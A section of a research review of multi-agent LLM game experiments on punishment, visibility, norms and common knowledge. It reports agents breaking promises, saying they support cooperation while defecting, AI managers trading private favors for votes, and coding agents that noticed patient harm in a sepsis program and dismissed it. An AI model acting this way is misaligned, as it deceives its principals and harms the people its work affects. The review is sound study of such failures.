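In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) gave agents almost ideal conditions for punishment. Four copies of one model played ten rounds. Each got 20 tokens per round and could pay into a shared fund, which returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four for every token paid in. All four then saw exactly what the others had paid, and each could assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others. A point cost the punisher one token and took three from the target.

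An agent that keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 by doing so, and a single peer can cancel that gain with four punishment points. Violations are public, and the evidence is accurate. When people play this game, the option to punish raises contributions in the final round from about 3 tokens to about 15. Teo ran this game with six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5.

| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment received per token contributed |
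|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.3 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.3 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | −2.0 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Contributions fell slightly at every size. The last column suggests this may be partly because the agents that contributed most also received most of the punishment in three of the six groups. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. Vinitsky and colleagues' learning agents had a classifier to help them choose targets, whereas these agents had only a list of contributions and their own judgment. But the pattern also changed when Teo called the points "fees" or "deductions", so we may not be able to infer much from it about any particular model.

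The agents showed almost no retaliation. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Human free-riders often retaliate, but the agents may have been unable to, because the prompts that Teo prints don't mention punishment received and state that targets will not learn who punished them. An agent that doesn't know it was punished can't retaliate or learn from the punishment to contribute more. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these models choose poor targets than that they ignore sanctions. It may also understate how much they punished, because the software recorded a zero for any answer it couldn't read.

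In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2026), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues had agents fish from a shared lake with a much narrower view of one another's actions. Each round, an agent decided how hard to fish, saw a short summary of what a few randomly chosen peers did, and then could pay to punish another agent. The agents then proposed rules in plain language and voted on them, and every agent received the winning rule word for word. The researchers tested seven models for up to 50 rounds, ending a run early if the lake was nearly empty or an agent starved.

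They then removed parts of this arrangement for three of the models. Groups lasted 16 rounds on average with neither the vote nor information about how well other agents were doing, 18 with only the information, and 27 with only the vote. A publicly announced rule therefore helped, even though each agent saw only a few of the others' catches. As with Hadfield and Weingast's guild, the agents had common knowledge of the rule, but here they did not have common knowledge of each breach.

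Gupta and colleagues never removed punishment from the groups of language models, so whether it helped is unknown. They removed it only from simple rule-following programs, whose cooperation then faded faster.

A milder sanction is to avoid bad partners. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), 12 agents play a public goods game in groups of four and rate their partners after each round. Agents with poor ratings get fewer chances to form groups, and the community excludes an agent whose average rating falls too low. Agents that contributed less than their partners got worse ratings, but the ratings had little effect on how much low contributors gave next (a coefficient of 0.07). Discussion within the group corrected low contributors several times as strongly (0.39). The community excluded fewer than 1% of agents, so most never saw an agent excluded.

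### A manager who can punish

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) also studies a central enforcer, like Ye and Steinhardt's platform. Five agents, one of them the manager, play 20 rounds of a public goods game. Only the manager sees what each agent contributed, while the others see the total. The manager can take tokens from agents or give them extra ones. The researchers tested six models, with five runs per condition, and counted an agent as cooperating if it contributed anything.

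Without a manager, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o almost always cooperated, Grok 3 cooperated 16% of the time, and Qwen Plus never did. With a manager, Grok cooperated fully and Qwen cooperated 56% to 76% of the time, depending on how the group chose the manager. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement leads models that would otherwise defect to cooperate.

However, only the groups with a manager could send messages in that comparison. In another of the paper's experiments, messaging without a manager raised cooperation to 95% for Grok and 62% for Qwen, so messaging may account for most of the improvement.

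Mixed groups are a cleaner test because all of them could communicate. Groups of five different models cooperated 99% to 100% of the time under an elected manager. Without a manager, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every group that included Qwen, and hardly fell in the group without it. But four copies of Claude kept a single Qwen agent cooperating without a manager. Having a punisher made the most difference in groups with two unreliable members.

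#### Hiding the messages and the sanctions

The same study also varied how agents could communicate. In groups without a manager, cooperation averaged 59% when agents could not communicate and 92% when they had a public channel, with or without private messages. With only private messages it averaged 70%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less than it did with no communication (31.5% against 55.5%). Most of these models therefore needed to make their promises to the whole group, not just to one member at a time.

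The other comparison varied what agents learned about punishments. In one condition, every agent learned whom the manager had punished and why. In another, only the punished agent learned this, a case the reinforcement learning experiments did not include. In the third, the punished agent lost tokens without learning who had taken them or why. The researchers measured how often agents contributed clearly less than they had promised.

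With public punishment, Claude, GPT-4o, Grok and DeepSeek V3 broke no promises. With anonymous punishment, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke between 2% and 4.3% of theirs, and DeepSeek still broke none. Gemini broke the most promises when only the target knew (11.3%, compared with 4.2% under public punishment). Qwen broke about a fifth of its promises whether punishment was public or anonymous.

These differences are mostly small, and the paper doesn't estimate how much results vary between runs. They suggest that publicity makes some models more honest, but not that hidden sanctions fail. The manager saw every violation in all three conditions, so the experiment didn't test enforcers with poor evidence.

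### Why models and prompts give different results

Some models seem to follow a habit instead of responding to the game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game without punishment. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 of them into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability. The group does best by paying nothing if that probability is below 50%, and by paying exactly 120 units in total if it is above 50%.

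Four of the five models paid about an equal share of the target at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero, so they lost every unit they paid. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which strategy would earn more at a given risk, but they kept paying nearly the same amount. When their partners were simple programs that never paid, the group could not reach the target, yet no model consistently paid nothing.

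A sanction is supposed to work by changing incentives. Agents like these would often comply without a threat, but they might also fail to respond to one. Similarly, Teo's agents hardly changed their contributions over ten rounds or in a round that Teo announced as the last, whereas people's contributions in the same game fell by almost one token per round.

The wording of the prompt can change how much agents contribute. Huynh and colleagues' original prompt described the pool as a "climate account" and suggested an equal split. Neutral wording made little difference, but most models paid less at zero risk when told that only their own cash mattered. Instructions also differ across the experiments with punishment. Seyedin and colleagues told agents to maximize their own earnings, Teo used a neutral prompt with no stated goal, and Gupta and colleagues started agents with attitudes such as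 preserving the lake for future generations. Differences in free-riding between these studies may reflect the instructions as much as the rules for punishment.

The choice of model also affects how long groups survive. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment with a fast-growing fish stock, it explained 28% of the variation in survival time, while whether agents started out altruistic or selfish explained 2%. Training models to reason at length has no consistent effect. Teo cites a 2025 paper by Piedrahita and colleagues, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, in which reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games. But in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 sustained the fish stock longest, often for all 50 rounds. More careful calculation may lead an agent to account for both the immediate gain from free-riding and the later loss to everyone if the fish run out.

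Larger models may also behave more as the theories assume. Teo's largest model adjusted its payments in response to others' payments about as much as people do, while the small models hardly adjusted theirs. Teo also cites a benchmark of 25 models, many of them more capable, in which agents stop cooperating in a known last round. The failures of a small Qwen model are therefore weak evidence about the strongest agents.

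### What agents do with other agents' beliefs

Members of a group may cooperate because they share a norm, because they copy one another, or because each benefits from cooperating. To tell these apart, Muralidharan and colleagues privately asked every agent after each round what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. The agents ran on four small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

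The agents' answers became more alike over 20 rounds. In groups that could talk, the standard deviation of answers about typical contributions fell from 0.85 to 0.10 tokens, out of a possible 10. For acceptable contributions it fell from 1.01 to 0.32, so agents agreed more about what was typical than about what was acceptable. The answers also predicted behavior. An agent that had contributed one token less than it considered acceptable raised its next contribution by about 0.2 tokens on average, though GPT-4o-mini did not.

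Each agent saw its own answers to the questions again in the next round, and this alone raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens. A designer might use that effect on purpose, but it makes the answers poor evidence of what agents would expect if nobody asked. The researchers also asked only about first-level beliefs. They did not ask what agents believed *others* thought they ought to do, which is the kind of belief a norm depends on in Bicchieri's account.

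Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, instead varied what they told models about a community's beliefs. In one of their games, two players each receive $3 if at least one of them does a job. The job costs $1.50, which they split if both do it. A selfish player should do the job only if the other is less than two-thirds likely to do it. Reporting a violator to a platform that acts on a single report has the same structure.

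The researchers varied the stated share of the community that believed doing the job was good, in steps from 0% to 100%. With no further guidance, three open-weight models became less willing to do the job as that share grew, and their willingness dropped sharply when the share reached about two-thirds. The models seem to have treated the community's belief as a forecast of the partner's behavior and left the job to the partner. When the prompt said that the user also cared about conforming and about acting consistently with stated beliefs, the trend reversed.

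If a platform announces that 90% of agents support reporting violators, an agent that reasons like these models may decide that its own report isn't needed, which is second-order free-riding. But the same announcement would encourage joint exclusions in the two-witness game, because there each agent wants to act when the other does.

Agents can also publicly support a norm without following it. In a prisoner's dilemma with prompts about conformity and consistency, all three models publicly endorsed cooperation when most of the community did, but then almost never cooperated. If the agents in the data service all declare that they will refuse agent 5's requests, their declarations alone don't justify two-thirds confidence.

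### Do they need common knowledge?

An appendix to *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) lists as an open question whether generative AI agents in practice coordinate rationally through common knowledge or rely on weaker forms of group knowledge. *Who Knows Who Knows?* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying this with a task involving keys and doors, in which agents must align their beliefs through conversation.

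*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the coordinated attack problem. Four agents, each running on a different model, first send a one-word message and then choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. An agent that hunts a hare always gets 3, and one that hunts the stag gets nothing unless the other three do too. Hunting the stag therefore has the higher expected score only if an agent is more than 30% confident that all the others will join. The paper cites earlier work in which one-word messages raised cooperation in this game from 0% to 96.7%.

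The experiment limited which messages each agent could see before choosing. In the *ring*, each agent saw the messages of its two neighbors but not those of the remaining player. In the *star*, one agent saw every message and the others saw only that agent's. The prompt described these limits in half of the groups. The table shows how often all four agents hunted the stag, over 20 groups and five rounds.

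| | Everyone sees every message | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents know what others can see | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Agents do not know | 100% | 100% | 80% |

In the ring, the agents lost the same messages in both rows. Knowing that some messages were missing stopped them. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that the description led agents to think about players with unknown intentions.

This resembles the electronic mail game, where a small doubt about one message prevents coordination even after many others have arrived. But not all of these agents followed its logic. In the ring with known limits, Mixtral and DeepSeek hunted the stag less than 10% of the time, while Llama did so 67% of the time and Qwen 59%. All four hunted together in only 5% of rounds, so Llama's attempts succeeded about 7% of the time, far below the 30% that would have justified them. Given what the others did, Mixtral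 and DeepSeek were right to hold back.

The groups that did not know about the limits on visibility coordinated without common knowledge. Their shorter prompts also left out the number of players, so an agent in the ring that saw two messages could easily think it had seen them all. These groups may have coordinated because their agents all acted on the same false belief that every message was public. However, groups with the shorter prompt did better even when everyone saw every message (100% against 70%), so some of the difference comes from the wording rather than from what agents knew about visibility.

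In another condition, one player always promised to hunt the stag and then hunted a hare. Every player saw all actions after each round, so the betrayal was public. The share of other agents hunting the stag fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second, but Qwen and Llama mostly kept hunting it, although success was impossible. They earned 0.45 points per round, compared with 2.42 for the models that stopped. Nobody could punish or exclude the liar, but the agents had strong shared evidence of a violation and many did not use it.

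#### Guessing what a partner will think

Other tests suggest that language models are weak at this kind of reasoning. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark by Agashe and colleagues. Agents did well on it when they could rely on the state of the environment, but poorly when they had to reason about a partner's beliefs. Most barely scored in the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own, much as the muddy children see every forehead except their own. Specially trained reinforcement-learning agents played it almost perfectly.

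Sometimes an agent avoids the problem on purpose. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents tried to hit a target number together. One agent recognized that the others might also be changing their guesses but wrote, "I think we must assume others are constant." An agent in the data service that made this assumption would expect the other relays to keep forwarding agent 5's requests because they did so yesterday.

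Agents can also coordinate through conventions, without working out who knows what. In a game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), one player can use a light to signal whether an animal is a cat or a dog, or reveal the animal and take a penalty. Revealing it works with any partner, but to avoid the penalty, the agents often used the light without having agreed on what it meant. According to *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), research on this kind of coordination finds that leading models coordinate well with copies of themselves and poorly with other models. Even copies of one model failed to coordinate in some tests where they had different roles.

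Five companies that all used the same model might therefore find it easier to agree on when to act, but their agents would also misread evidence in the same way. If the companies used different models, they would do better to write down what each signal means.

Large groups can also have more trouble agreeing. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), agents repeatedly chose between two opinions, each updating its choice about ten times. Smaller groups settled on one opinion, while a group of 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B kept splitting at first. The models are old, and the agents had little to guide them except what others chose, because neither opinion was better. A group that has to agree on which of several violators to punish could face the same problem.

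These experiments support the weaker forms of group knowledge more than common knowledge. The agents often coordinate when messages merely appear public, when they share habits, or when someone states the rule. None of the experiments shows an agent working through the levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" and acting on the result.

### When every agent could step in

Even agents with the same goal can each leave a problem for the others to handle. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran on the same Claude model. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, they built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average costs below $1,000 per patient.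 No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and cost.

Teams of agents chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, however. In a second task, which involved a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

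The researchers looked for *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Another AI model read the agents' records and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Some agents that noticed harm ignored it, explained it away or said it was another agent's job.

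The table gives the average gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team. The last column shows how much of that gain disappears once the researchers account for whether anyone tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
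| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

The *safety lead* was one programmer who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The document set out safety requirements, and every programmer received it. Only the lead and the document together reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. The lead alone worked for three of the five models and unevenly for the others, and the document alone helped modestly and inconsistently.

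All nine agents could read the group chat, but its average gain was not statistically significant. It helped somewhat with the two most capable models. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either.

A public channel can spread news of a problem, but someone has to find the problem first. In the sepsis task, every programmer could run the whole program, but each was assigned only one part, and the harm appeared only when somebody ran the whole. The data service would have a similar problem if the relays shared their logs and agent 5 split its traffic among them. Any agent could find the violation by adding up the logs, but each might leave that to the others. Assigning an agent to add them up each minute could help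 more than a channel where anyone may raise concerns. The document gives everyone the same standard, and it seems to have made the programmers more cautious in their own work without making them check anyone else's.

These agents had a common goal and a manager, and nobody could punish anyone, so their failures were not second-order free-riding in the usual sense. They kept to their assigned tasks, as their training encourages, rather than holding back to avoid the burden of punishing. The evidence is also limited because the researchers tested only Claude models, and in the recommender task, testing and fixing clearly explained the gap for only one of them.

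Rival companies would also have to trust whoever held the role. When Seyedin and colleagues paid managers 5 tokens per round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began to offer private favors for votes. Claude and Qwen had done this even without pay. Groups made up of a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 4 of 48. A safety lead in the data service would need a fixed term or outside checks, and the other companies would need to see its calculations.

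### Which studies varied what agents could see

Only some of these experiments changed visibility at all, and they changed different things.

| Study | Who could punish | Who saw violations | What the researchers varied about visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teo | Every agent | Every agent | Nothing |
| Gupta and colleagues | Every agent | Agents that happened to sample the violator | Nothing about individual violations |
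| Muralidharan and colleagues | Every agent, through ratings | The violator's group | Nothing about violations, only whether groups could talk |
| Seyedin and colleagues | The manager | The manager | Messages and punishments |
| Huynh and colleagues | Nobody | Every agent | Nothing |
| Klingborg and colleagues | Nobody | Nobody, since each game had one round | Nothing about conduct, only the stated beliefs of a community |
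| El Mir and colleagues | Nobody | Every agent, after each round | Messages, and whether agents knew about the limits |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Nobody | Any agent that tested the whole program | Channels and documents, but not access to evidence of harm |

No study in the table let agents punish one another and also varied which agents saw a violation. To test the four premises directly, researchers could give agent 1 a log that shows a violation, let it refuse agent 5's requests at some risk to itself, and vary only what it knows about the other agents' logs.
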